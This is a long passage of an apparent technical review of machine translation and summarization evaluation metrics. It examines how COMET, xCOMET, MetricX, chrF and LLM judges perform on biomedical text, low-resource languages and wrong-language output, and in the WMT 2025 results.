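COMET's tau on biomedical text was low at every stage of fine-tuning. The first pass raised tau by about 0.21 on both kinds of text, so much of what COMET learns from WMT's ratings carries over to medicine. Later passes lowered biomedical tau only slightly, so forgetting does not explain COMET's weakness there.

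Another possible cause is the pre-trained encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, which may model medical language poorly. Zouhar and colleagues trained it further on text from each domain and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. As perplexity fell, BERTScore matched human ratings more closely, but COMET did not. Both metrics use this encoder, so COMET did not benefit from the same improvement that helped BERTScore. The ratings used to train COMET are the more likely cause. For example, a metric trained on ratings in which a quarter of errors are major has had less chance to learn which medical errors are serious.

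Training on biomedical ratings raised COMET's tau on biomedical text from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000, averaged over eight training runs. The first thousand ratings produced more than half of the gain. COMET's design therefore does not prevent it from scoring this kind of text.

Some of this improvement may have little to do with medicine. Zouhar and colleagues kept each document's ratings together when they split the data into training and test sets, but both sets came from the same pool of linguists and the same translation systems. COMET could have learned how strict these linguists were, or which systems tended to make serious errors. A test with new raters and new systems would separate these effects from adaptation to biomedical text.

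### Whether the baseline is neutral

The comparison assumes that string-based metrics work equally well in both domains. That assumption is doubtful, because BLEU and chrF improved on biomedical text in the table while TER got worse. The drop in the fine-tuned metrics' average lead therefore depends heavily on the baseline. The lead falls from 0.152 to 0.007 against BLEU alone, but only from 0.146 to 0.120 against TER alone.

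Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, reanalysed the biomedical ratings using segment-level accuracy with ties, comparing only translations of the same source. For English–Russian, BLEU scored nearly 20 percentage points higher than a dummy metric that calls every pair a tie, whereas on WMT's news text it barely beat the dummy. They suggest that BLEU benefits from the literal, formulaic language of biomedical writing. If so, BLEU's improvement, rather than a decline in COMET, explains part of COMET's smaller lead.

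Comparing the fine-tuned metrics with BERTScore avoids this problem, since BERTScore's tau hardly changed. Their tau was on average 0.070 higher than BERTScore's on WMT text and 0.007 lower on biomedical text. Formulaic text might also be easier for BERTScore to score, but a change in BLEU can't affect this comparison.

The large number of error-free segments is another concern. For Chinese–English, Schmidt and colleagues found that no metric consistently beat the dummy, because so many translations had no errors. Two segments picked at random are both error-free about 52% of the time in the biomedical data and 20% in WMT's. Suppose these tied pairs count as neither agreements nor disagreements but stay in the total, and a metric orders the remaining pairs as well as before. Its tau is then multiplied by 0.48/0.80, or 0.6, which would reduce the fine-tuned metrics' lead from 0.145 to 0.087.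 That is still well above the lead of 0.051 that Zouhar and colleagues measured. The ties would also have lowered the tau of BLEU, chrF and BERTScore, but all three rose.

A narrow range of quality is also an unlikely explanation. The biomedical translations had fewer faulty segments than the WMT translations, but the faults were worse. The difference between clean and faulty segments alone gives the biomedical scores a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for WMT.

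The loss of accuracy is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. The evidence also comes from only one field, as Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge, and the biomedical data differs from WMT's in more than its subject. In *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) prefers to define a domain by where its text comes from, because topic labels are vague and a "medical" dataset may contain anything from clinical reports to public health leaflets. By that definition, Zouhar and colleagues' study shows that COMET does less well on one new source of data, but not how much of the difference is due to medicine and how much to new raters or systems.

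### The same raters and systems in three fields

Schmidt and colleagues designed their own test to separate these influences. The same six systems translated English news, documents from the European Medicines Agency, and log entries by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants. For each target language (German, Korean or Chinese), the same annotators rated the translations of all three kinds of text with Error Span Annotation. All the metrics tested were quality estimation metrics, which work without a reference.

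At the segment level, three fine-tuned metrics seemed to work as well on the English–Chinese plant logs as on news, with average accuracies of 0.62 and 0.60. But noise in the ratings can hide a metric's errors. For German, four people had rated each translation of the news and medicines texts. Replacing one person's score with the average of all four raised the metrics' accuracy from 0.54 to 0.60 on news but only from 0.50 to 0.53 on the medicines text, so the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.07. Averaging the scores of four metrics brought no improvement, which suggests that the metrics tend to make the same mistakes.

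At the system level, the difference was clearer. On news, the metrics' soft pairwise accuracy was about 0.85 to 0.91, close to the agreement between annotators. On the plant logs, annotators agreed at 0.96 or above, but the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.87.

With so few systems, misjudging one can produce much of such a gap. In German, both annotators ranked Microsoft's Azure translator third of five on the plant logs, but the fine-tuned metrics ranked it last, which alone reverses the order of two of the ten pairs of systems.

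The metrics also gave inaccurate estimates of the overall level of quality. Schmidt and colleagues put all scores on a common scale and compared each metric's average in each field with the annotators' average. On the plant logs, fine-tuned metrics scored translations 0.37 standard deviations too low. One of them, xCOMET, also marks the words it counts as errors. It marked 46% of the text that annotators had marked in news and 80% in the plant logs, but the annotators considered only 23% of what it marked in the logs to be wrong. Log entries are terse and full of abbreviations, and the metric seems to mark much of this unusual language as wrong.

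Remedy, another metric in the test, learns from pairs of better and worse translations, as a reward model does. It often agreed most closely with the annotators on single segments, with an accuracy of 0.69 on the Chinese plant logs. But its average score was 0.30 to 0.48 too high on the plant logs and 0.28 to 0.39 too low on the medicines text. Such errors are to be expected from a loss that only compares scores, and they make Remedy unreliable for judging whether a system translates plant logs better than medicines text.

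GEMBA, now using GPT-4o, had no consistent bias of this kind, though its segment-level accuracy was lower than Remedy's. Its poor result in the earlier study is therefore weak evidence about LLM judges built on later models.

### Software text, memes and law

Companies that translate software and product information work with button labels, specifications and help pages. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) tested whether metrics could distinguish a machine translation from a human editor's correction of it. On data from the translation company LILT, COMETKiwi identified the corrected version only slightly more often than chance, and GEMBA did worse. These weak results are partly expected, because the two versions are often almost identical and editors also make changes to suit a client's taste.

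COMETKiwi also fails on points that aren't matters of taste. French requires a non-breaking space before an exclamation mark, but COMETKiwi gave 84.83 both to a translation with the space and to one without it, because its tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, discards the difference. Another English source was an exercise with a blank to fill in. COMETKiwi gave 78.89 to the German translation that kept the blank and 84.20 to one that wrongly supplied the missing word.

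Informal and humorous text poses a different problem. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) compared ways of translating Russian memes into English, some of which gave the translation model an analysis of the joke. Three reference-free neural metrics tended to rank unaided translation among the best methods and translation with the analysis among the worst, the reverse of the human ranking. The metrics gave higher scores to translations close to the source, which often lose the joke.

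*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) found a similar split when translation models received instructions about audience and purpose. xCOMET and an LLM judge disagreed in 21–50% of cases on conversations and social media, and in about 10% on more formal text. This evidence is weaker because it compares two automatic scores. The references were also rather formal, which could lead xCOMET to penalize a suitably casual translation.

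The evidence on legal text is unclear. In *Domain-Specific Quality Estimation for Machine Translation in Low-Resource Scenarios*, Gurav, Ranu and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on healthcare, legal, tourism and general text translated from English into five Indian languages. They call law the hardest field, but their best average correlation for legal text was 0.65, slightly above the 0.64 for general text. The languages also differ by field, and the legal data doesn't include Hindi or Marathi. Without an untrained baseline on the same translations, we can't tell from these figures whether a judge is weak or the test is unusual.

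Automatic metrics can still rank systems as specialists do in an unfamiliar field. On the Greek medical and philosophical texts in the study by Zainaldin and colleagues, both the specialists and most of the metrics gave Gemini the highest average score, followed by Claude and then ChatGPT. But with only three systems, a random ordering would match the specialists' one time in six.

### Adapting a metric without new ratings

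Even 1,000 expert ratings are expensive, and few companies have them, but many have translations that their editors have corrected. Hämmerl and colleagues used such corrections in two ways to train COMETKiwi further.

One method turns each correction into a score. It treats the corrected version as a reference, measures the machine translation's similarity to it with a variant of chrF, and trains the metric to predict the result. The other method uses pairs, with the corrected version as the better translation. If the metric scores the better translation x⁺ and the worse one x⁻, the loss is

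max(0, m − (x⁺ − x⁻))

with the margin m set to 0.02. The loss is zero once the better translation is ahead by at least the margin.

Training only on scores improved the metric's correlation with professional ratings across different sentences, but on LILT's data it made the metric worse at choosing between two versions of the same sentence. Training only on pairs had the opposite effect. Many pairs were in the wrong order at the start, and training reduced the loss by compressing the metric's scores into a band about twice as wide as the margin. The metric could then order two versions of one sentence, but its scores no longer distinguished well between good and bad translations of different sentences.

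Training on a combination of 10,000 scored translations and 5,000 pairs, less than 1% of the amount of data in COMETKiwi's original training, improved both abilities. Across LILT's data and a public collection, training on pairs, alone or combined with scores, raised the share of correct choices by 6.1 to 13.8 percentage points. Noise in the editors' choices therefore does not fully explain the original failure.

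Hämmerl and colleagues tested whether metrics catch rare errors in details such as long numbers, capital letters and non-breaking spaces. On the part of the test drawn from LILT's data, COMETKiwi was right 45% of the time. The combined training and a tokenizer that preserves spaces raised this to 64%, and adding another 5,000 artificial pairs containing such errors raised it to 90%. After that addition, however, the metric chose the editors' versions somewhat less often on ordinary text, perhaps because the editors had not followed these rules consistently.

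## Unfamiliar languages and failures absent from the training data

Most fine-tuned metrics use encoders pre-trained on about a hundred languages, but the human ratings used for fine-tuning cover far fewer. WMT's direct assessment ratings up to 2023 come from 37 translation directions, 30 of them into or out of English. COMET still returns a score for a translation into Wolof, or for one that is in Russian when it should be in Ukrainian, although its training ratings contain almost no examples of either.

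### How a metric learns a language's usual score

Even where ratings exist, they differ greatly by language. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found an average human score of 0.84 out of 1 for English–German but 0.51 for English–Gujarati. Weaker translation systems probably explain much of the gap, and stricter raters may explain some of it.

A metric trained to minimize squared error has a reason to use these averages. It can't read the quality of a translation exactly, so the prediction with the lowest expected error lies between what it reads and the usual score for the language:

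prediction = w × (quality as read) + (1 − w) × (average for the language)

If quality and reading errors follow normal distributions, w is var(q) / (var(q) + var(e)), as in the earlier formulas. Suppose w is 0.7 and two translations both read as 80 out of 100. The German one gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 84 = 81 and the Gujarati one gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 51 = 71. The Gujarati translation scores ten points lower than the German one because earlier translations into Gujarati were poor. The less accurately a metric reads a language, the smaller w is and the more the quality of earlier translations affects the score.

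Zouhar, Chen and colleagues produced the effect by retraining COMET on altered ratings. When they removed the lowest quarter of the English–Chinese ratings, COMET's average score for a fixed set of English–Chinese translations rose from 0.770 to 0.789. When they removed the highest quarter instead, it fell to 0.751. Removing the low Chinese ratings also raised the average for German from 0.770 to 0.783, although the German ratings had not changed.

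A constant shift doesn't affect a comparison of two systems in one language, but it matters when a developer compares scores across languages, for instance to decide where a system most needs work, or applies one quality threshold to all of them.

### Equal quality in nine languages

Measuring this bias requires translations that are equally good in different languages, and ordinary ratings can't establish that because different people rate each language. In *XQ-MEval*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) made such translations by adding errors to good ones. They started with 102 English sentences and their human translations into Chinese, Japanese, Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian, French, Spanish, Sinhala and German. GPT-4o inserted one major error at a time: an addition, an omission, a mistranslation or an untranslated phrase. Native speakers discarded unsuitable errors, and the researchers then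 combined up to five errors in one sentence.

They scored the results with nine metrics. For each metric and number of errors, they averaged the scores in each of the nine languages, then divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. An unbiased metric would get 0%.

| Metric | One error | Five errors |
|---|---|---|
| *String-based* | | |
| spBLEU | 1.5% | 10.0% |
| chrF++ | 7.6% | 16.2% |
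| *Fine-tuned, with reference* | | |
| BLEURT | 1.6% | 13.8% |
| COMET 2022 | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| xCOMET-XL | 10.0% | 28.7% |
| MetricX-23 | 22.8% | 24.0% |
| *Fine-tuned, without reference* | | |
| COMETKiwi 2022 | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| COMETKiwi 2023 | 6.1% | 18.9% |
| MetricX-23-QE | 23.6% | 15.4% |

The percentages don't show which metric is most biased, because they depend on where each scale starts. MetricX predicts an error score, with 0 for a perfect translation, so a small difference between languages is a large percentage of the mean. COMET averages above 0.3 even for empty translations, which makes its differences look small.

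Scores from the two string-based metrics also vary across languages, even though these metrics aren't trained on ratings. So some of the variation must have another cause, such as one wrong phrase taking up a larger share of the sentence in some languages. *XQ-MEval* is good evidence that scores aren't comparable across languages, but weaker evidence that the training ratings are the cause.

Developers of multilingual systems often compare them by averaging a metric over languages. If the systems cover the same languages, the comparison cancels constant shifts in each language's scores, but not differences in how sensitive the metric is to errors. Suppose each major error lowers the score by 8 points in German but only 3 in Lao. System A makes one fewer major error per sentence than system B in German, and two more in Lao. B makes fewer errors overall, but A has the higher average score because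 it gains 8 points in German and loses only 6 in Lao.

Liu and colleagues propose to rescale the scores in each language before averaging:

z = (score − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the metric's scores in that language, calculated from a constructed set of translations with equal numbers at each quality level. Calculating them from the outputs of real systems instead would erase true differences in quality between languages.

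Rescaling produced modest gains. In a test with ten artificial systems and all nine languages, it raised COMET's Kendall's tau from 0.89 to 0.93 and MetricX-23's from 0.83 to 0.88. For single translations pooled across languages, COMET's tau rose from 0.42 to 0.48, so most of the disagreement at that level has another cause. The test translations also came from the same collection used to compute μ and σ, which favors the method.

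### African and Indian languages

In less-studied languages, metrics may also fail to rank translations within the language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compares metrics with human ratings in 144 translation directions, and counts a language as high-resource if it has at least 50 million translated sentence pairs. The figures are average Spearman rank correlations for the best variant of each metric:

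| Source and target | chrF++ | xCOMET | BLASER 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high-resource | 0.418 | 0.601 | 0.619 |
| Low-resource source | 0.430 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| Low-resource target | 0.424 | 0.447 | 0.470 |
| Both low-resource | 0.389 | 0.385 | 0.489 |

xCOMET's lead over chrF++ shrinks from 0.183 to nothing, while chrF++ itself hardly changes. A narrower range of quality would have lowered both. BLASER 3, which the same project developed, keeps more of its lead. It uses a fixed encoder built for a very large number of languages, and its training ratings cover 204 directions.

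The most detailed results for Africa come from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*. They collected more than 63,000 ratings of translated news in 13 language pairs, from six translation systems in most of them, and used part of the data to train a metric of their own. These are Spearman correlations for three of the ten test languages and the average of all ten:

| Metric | Amharic | Kikuyu | Emakhuwa | Average |
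|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | 0.441 | 0.599 | 0.414 | 0.486 |
| COMET 2022 | 0.548 | 0.263 | 0.198 | 0.342 |
| AfriCOMET 1.1 | 0.604 | 0.693 | 0.237 | 0.538 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.659 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.555 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.629 | 0.765 | 0.327 | 0.626 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.605 | 0.735 | 0.487 | 0.625 |

Of the ten languages, COMET beat chrF++ only in Amharic and, barely, in Hausa. These are also the only two in the pre-training data of COMET's encoder, XLM-RoBERTa. The comparison favors chrF++ somewhat, because Li and colleagues cleaned the data by removing translations with very high human ratings and very low chrF scores, or the reverse.

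Comparing AfriCOMET with COMET and SSA-COMET helps separate the effect of the encoder from that of the ratings. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) kept training on ratings from well-resourced languages but replaced the encoder with one pre-trained on African languages. AfriCOMET 1.1 averages 0.538, far above COMET, without any African training ratings. SSA-COMET adds those ratings and reaches 0.626. Part of the gain comes from training on several combinations of source, translation and reference. Without this training method, the two metrics average 0.481 and 0.573, so the new encoder still contributes more than the new ratings.

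By contrast, further pre-training of the encoder did not help COMET on biomedical text. A plausible reason for the difference is that XLM-RoBERTa could already represent the languages of the medical abstracts, but has little basis for representing a sentence in Kikuyu.

Esperanto fits this explanation. COMET and MetricX were trained without Esperanto ratings, but *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports that both agreed with human judgments better than BLEU and chrF++ did for translation to and from Spanish. XLM-RoBERTa's pre-training data included Esperanto, and much of the language's vocabulary resembles that of other European languages.

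Li and colleagues attribute SSA-COMET's poor result in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, to its encoder, which wasn't trained on the language. But SSA-COMET was also trained without any Emakhuwa ratings, so either gap could explain the result. Gemini did better with five rated Emakhuwa translations in its prompt.

Results for Indian languages are more favorable to ordinary metrics. *IndicMT Eval* (2022) compared 16 metrics on 7,000 MQM annotations in Tamil, Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam, and found that pre-trained metrics such as COMET agreed best with human judgments. Indic-COMET, a version of COMET trained on these annotations, did better still, including on some Indian languages absent from that training. *How Good is Zero-Shot MT Evaluation for Low Resource Indian Languages?* (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about Assamese, Kannada, Maithili and Punjabi, where the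 best Kendall's tau was 0.32 and artificial training data brought little improvement. But 0.32 alone doesn't show that the metrics got worse. In the biomedical study, several versions of COMET had a tau of about 0.3 on WMT's own data, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Output in the wrong language

A translation into the wrong language is useless to most readers, but it may be fluent and accurate. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues used COMET to score one online translation system's outputs with Ukrainian references. The system's Ukrainian translations scored 0.832 on average, and its Russian translations of the same sentences scored 0.807. Chinese translations averaged 0.540, still higher than unrelated but fluent Ukrainian sentences (0.472) and empty translations (0.329).

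COMET probably fails to penalize translations in the wrong language because its encoder gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in different languages. These similar vectors let COMET compare a translation with its source, and help it score languages that have no ratings in its training data. COMET would have to learn to penalize the wrong language from rated examples of that error, but older translation systems seldom made it.

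Language models make this mistake more often. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, some systems produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin script instead of Cyrillic. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the organizers had tried to guard against such errors by naming the target language in the prompt for one of their LLM judges, because fluent text in the wrong language often gets high scores from metrics that work without a reference. These systems still passed the automatic filter and reached the human raters.

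Lavie and colleagues used the resulting ratings to test whether metrics can find catastrophic translations, defined as those with an ESA score below 10 out of 100. A metric flags every translation that it scores below some threshold. Precision, P, is the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic, and recall, R, is the share of catastrophic translations that it flags. The two combine into

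F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Lavie and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each rater on these same translations, so the results are the best a single threshold could achieve. A developer who had to set the threshold in advance would do worse.

A rater with no information can always flag everything. Recall is then 1 and precision is p, the share of translations that are catastrophic, which gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). No rater can fall below this floor, so the lowest figure in each column is a good estimate of it:

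| Rater | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 86% | 78% | 98% |
| Claude 4 | 73% | 61% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 84% |
| COMETKiwi 2022 | 55% | 58% | 84% |
| Polyic-3 | 33% | 67% | 81% |
| COMET 2022 | 42% | 30% | 79% |
| chrF | 17% | 36% | 80% |
| Lowest in column | 7% | 18% | 76% |

Polyic-3 is a COMET-style metric that doesn't use a reference translation. Solving for the share of catastrophic translations suggests about 4% for Serbian, 10% for Bhojpuri and 61% for Arabic. The F1 of 79% for Arabic is therefore barely better than flagging every translation would achieve, while the 42% for Serbian shows that the metric can detect catastrophic translations, though poorly. The Arabic raters were probably penalizing a failure to follow instructions, since many Egyptians can read Modern Standard Arabic.

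The low figure for chrF on Serbian is odd. Latin text shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference, so chrF should score it near 0. Either the raters accepted some translations in Latin script, or many of the catastrophic translations had faults other than their script.

The second human had no such advantage in the other languages tested, scoring 24% in Estonian, 46% in Icelandic and 13% in Russian, compared with 23%, 54% and 15% for GPT-4.1. People readily notice when a translation is in the wrong language, but they often disagree about whether an ordinary bad translation is a disaster.

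### Nonsense and empty output

Some metrics also fail on text that is obviously broken. For *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) saved six versions of Japanese–Chinese translation models, mostly from early in training, when the output was repetitive nonsense. COMETKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT had trouble ranking the worst of them. UvA-MT, which scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns it, rated the worst version about as highly as the systems submitted to WMT. This may be because repeated text is easy to predict. The test covers one language pair, but metric developers rarely test on output this bad.

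A plausible metric score does not guarantee a good translation. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues found that COMETKiwi scored eight of 550 German–English translations below an empty line. Scores from embedding-based metrics can also be hard to interpret in Fongbe, a language of Benin. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports BERTScores between 0.832 and 0.884 for three systems, although people rated the best system about twice as high as the other two.

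### Why average agreement hides useless output

A metric can be bad at judging which of two plausible translations is better but good at noticing that a translation is useless, or the reverse. In WMT's 2025 test, Claude 4's average segment-level accuracy was 0.352, far below chrF's 0.554, but Claude 4 was much better at finding catastrophic translations into Serbian and Bhojpuri.

A metric that can't recognize useless output can have higher pairwise accuracy than one that always does, because pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight. Suppose 4% of outputs are useless, so that about 8% of random pairs contain one useless and one plausible output. If one metric orders 75% of plausible pairs correctly but does no better than chance when an output is useless, its accuracy is 0.92 × 75% + 0.08 × 50% = 73.0%. If another orders only 70% of plausible pairs correctly but always ranks useless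 output below plausible output, its accuracy is 0.92 × 70% + 0.08 × 100% = 72.4%.

Separate checks can catch some of these failures. *Omnilingual MT* multiplies each metric's score by a language identifier's confidence that the output is in the target language. This raised xCOMET's correlation with human judgments from 0.316 to 0.391 without a reference, and from 0.450 to 0.478 with both source and reference, but slightly lowered chrF++'s correlation, from 0.414 to 0.404. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues recommend setting the score to 0 for output that is empty or in the wrong language. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) reports chrF next to SSA-COMET because a large gap between the two can reveal fluent text with the wrong meaning. Such checks work only for failures someone has anticipated, and language identification is harder for closely related dialects than for Russian and Chinese.

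## New kinds of translation and summarization system

People can only rate the outputs of systems that already exist. According to Lavie and colleagues, the 2022 version of COMET was trained on ratings of WMT translations from 2017 to 2019 and on one other collection, so its training data included few or no translations by general language models. Newer systems can fail in ways that older ones seldom did. They can also produce good translations and summaries that resemble neither the older outputs nor the references. Either could lower a metric's agreement with human raters, even on subjects and languages that its training data covered.

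### Summarization metrics chosen on old ratings

For years, researchers judged summarization metrics by the human ratings from TAC 2008 and 2009, which Peyrard and his critics argued about. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) tested eight metrics on these ratings and on a new collection of ratings, REALSumm. It covers 25 neural systems that summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Eleven are extractive, meaning they copy sentences from the article, and 14 are abstractive, meaning they write their own.

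To rate a summary, Bhandari and colleagues split the reference summary into short facts. The reference summary of a football match report contained 13, such as the score and the name of the winning manager. Four crowd workers marked which facts a reader could infer from the summary being rated, and the majority decided. One system's summary contained 7 of the 13, so it scored 0.54. The score measures how much of the reference's content a summary covers and does not penalize false statements or clumsy writing.

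JS-2 and MoverScore, an embedding-based metric, were the best metrics on the TAC ratings, but their system-level correlation with human scores was only about 0.1 on the new extractive systems. ROUGE-2 was significantly better than every other metric on the abstractive systems and on all 25 systems together. Choosing MoverScore for its TAC results would therefore have meant using one of the weaker metrics for the systems of 2020.

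The result for extractive systems is less certain than the others. With 11 systems, the correlation between two unrelated sets of scores has a standard error of about 0.3, and no metric was significantly better than the rest. MoverScore was good at comparing extractive summaries of the same article, with a correlation of 0.74, but its correlation for whole systems was only 0.05. Averaging over 100 articles may have left the systems so close in quality that small biases in the metric determined how it ranked them.

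None of the eight metrics was trained on human ratings, so narrow training data can't explain these failures. But researchers had compared many metrics on the same few ratings and favored the ones that did best, which is a mild form of fitting to those ratings. Bhandari and colleagues describe the risk as overfitting to a dataset.

They also compared only the best *k* systems, as ranked by people, and lowered *k* step by step:

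| Ratings | Agreement as *k* falls |
|---|---|
| TAC 2008 | falls, and becomes negative for the smallest groups |
| TAC 2009 | negative for ROUGE-2 when *k* is below 50 |
| New, abstractive | stays high for ROUGE-2 |
| New, extractive | rises for all three versions of ROUGE |
| New, both kinds together | falls, and becomes negative for the smallest groups |

The groups are small and Bhandari and colleagues ran no significance tests here, so the differences between rows may be partly noise. But a narrow range of quality should lower agreement in every row, and agreement fell in only some. The row that mixes extractive and abstractive systems is especially relevant to a new generation of systems. ROUGE-2 agreed well with people on abstractive systems alone, but not on the best systems of both kinds. Perhaps copied sentences and rewritten ones with the same content share different numbers of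 word pairs with the reference.

The old and new ratings come from different tasks. TAC's systems summarized several documents at once and its ratings used several references, while the new systems summarized one article with one reference. Some of the change may therefore come from the task rather than the systems.

Tang, Goyal and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2023). Their benchmark, AggreFact, combines nine sets of human annotations of factual errors and sorts the summaries by the generation of model that wrote them. They found that much of the recent progress in detecting errors was on summaries from older models, and that detectors had improved less on summaries from the newer models people were using.

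In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), Goyal, Li and Durrett found that people strongly preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of systems trained on news datasets, but metrics that compare a summary with a reference gave the trained systems higher scores. Those systems had learned to imitate the style of the references, and GPT-3 had not. Metrics that don't use references were also unreliable.

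More recent results are no better for reference-based metrics. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation*, found that ROUGE can rank the same systems differently when the references change. They also found little or no correlation between metric scores and human judgments of summaries written by language models, across several genres of text. A narrow range of quality could partly explain the weak correlation, since strong language models seldom write terrible summaries.

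### Translation metrics and language models

In 2024, WMT's organizers examined the same concern in translation and concluded that fine-tuned metrics still worked well on translations by language models. The most careful ratings behind this conclusion, the MQM ratings, covered 68,502 segments from 32 systems but only three language pairs, according to *Remedy* (2025).

The 2025 test was much broader and harder. It had 16 language pairs, paragraph-length segments and source texts that an automatic estimator had picked for their difficulty. These are the average results for the 14 pairs with references, using soft pairwise accuracy for systems and accuracy with ties for segments:

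| Metric | Uses reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *String- and embedding-based* | | | |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| *Fine-tuned* | | | |
| MetricX-25-Ref | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET 2022 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMETKiwi 2022 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| *LLM judges* | | | |
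| TASER, with reference | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER, without reference | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| *Deliberately uninformed* | | | |
| Translation only | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source only | no | 0.509 | 0.193 |

TASER is a prompt for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The last two rows show fine-tuned models, one that sees only the translation and one that sees only the source text, so neither can check a translation against anything.

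LLM judges ranked systems most accurately, followed by metrics that predate language models. COMETKiwi did worst among the ordinary metrics in the table. Although it is given both the source and the translation, it ranked systems less accurately than the model given only the translation, and barely more accurately than the one given no translation. Results were similar for the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, where COMETKiwi scored 0.517 at the system level and GPT-4.1 scored 0.725.

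A statistically significant difference in metric scores can be too small to suggest that people would also prefer the higher-scoring system. Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for an 80% chance that people would also find a significant difference. For COMET, the gap was 0.017, although a gap of 0.0041 was usually enough for statistical significance in COMET's own scores. For BLEU, the figures were 3.0 and 0.87. Testing on more sentences can make a difference in metric scores more certain without making people more likely to agree with it.

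### Why LLM judges looked weak on single segments

GPT-4.1 had the best system-level result in 2025, but at the segment level it was less accurate than the model that sees only the translation. The other LLM judges the organizers tested did even worse. The way the measure treats ties probably explains much of this.

The source-only model ties every pair of translations and gets credit only when people tied them too, so its accuracy of 0.193 is the average share of pairs that people tied. Random guessing with no ties would get half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of 0.40. Eleven of the twelve general language models scored below 0.40, including Claude 4, whose system-level result shows that it was not guessing.

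Those models probably gave several translations of a text the same round score. Suppose that a judge ties 65% of pairs, whether or not people tied them, and correctly orders 80% of the others on which people had a preference. Its accuracy is

0.65 × 0.193 + 0.35 × 0.807 × 0.80 = 0.35

which is Claude 4's result. If chrF never tied, its accuracy of 0.554 means that it correctly ordered 69% of the pairs on which people had a preference. A judge can thus make better decisions than chrF whenever it makes one and still get a much lower score. The calibration step doesn't help, because it can turn small differences into ties but can't separate equal scores.

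Ties are a limitation for some uses. A developer who wants the best of 16 translations gains little from a judge that scores ten of them at 85 out of 100. But the low segment-level results don't show that language models misunderstand the translations.

### Possible causes of the 2025 reversal

Ties can't explain why chrF also beat COMET, because COMET hardly ever produces them. COMET was still ahead on the 2024 English–German data. Lavie and colleagues suggest several causes: difficult source texts, longer segments, fewer segments per language pair, and a wider variety of languages and translation quality.

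They first checked whether soft pairwise accuracy explained the unexpectedly strong results of string-based metrics. At the system level, switching to ordinary pairwise accuracy made almost no difference, moving chrF from 0.789 to 0.783 and COMET from 0.709 to 0.701. They did not repeat this check at the segment level. Metric-tuned systems account for more of the gap between chrF and COMET. Leaving them out raised COMET to 0.770, but chrF was still slightly ahead at 0.786.

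Longer segments are a plausible cause because most of WMT's ratings up to 2024 were of single sentences. SEGALE-QE allows a rough test of this. It splits each paragraph into sentences, aligns them with the source, scores each sentence with a version of MetricX and averages the results. If length were the main problem, splitting the paragraphs should have helped. But SEGALE-QE scored 0.654 for systems and 0.509 for segments, below MetricX-25-QE on both. The two metrics may differ in other ways, though, and alignment errors could have cancelled a benefit.

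Old training ratings are another possible cause. MetricX-25 uses a language model with 12 billion parameters and is far larger than COMET. Its training ratings run from 2015 to 2023 and cover more recent translations. When given a reference translation, it matched COMET at the segment level and led by only 0.018 at the system level. A few more years of similar ratings evidently did not solve the problem, perhaps because most were still ratings of output from conventional translation systems.

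Less familiar languages probably contributed, given the results for African and Indian languages in the previous section, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) rescored WMT's 2025 translations in seven language pairs, including English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, using three fine-tuned metrics that work without references. Kendall's tau between the metric and human rankings of the systems in each pair averaged only 0.29 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for CometKiwi-XL and 0.12 for xCOMET-XL. On single segments, each metric agreed with people about which translation was better 56% to 58% of the time.

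Kanojia and colleagues also compared the errors that xCOMET marks with those that people marked. People marked an average of 0.72 errors per paragraph, and xCOMET marked 6.77. Paragraphs in which people marked more errors tended to have lower quality scores (a correlation of −0.69), but the correlation for xCOMET's count was only −0.14. As with the plant logs, xCOMET seems to mark text as faulty because the text is unlike its training examples.

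### When the reference is worse than the translation

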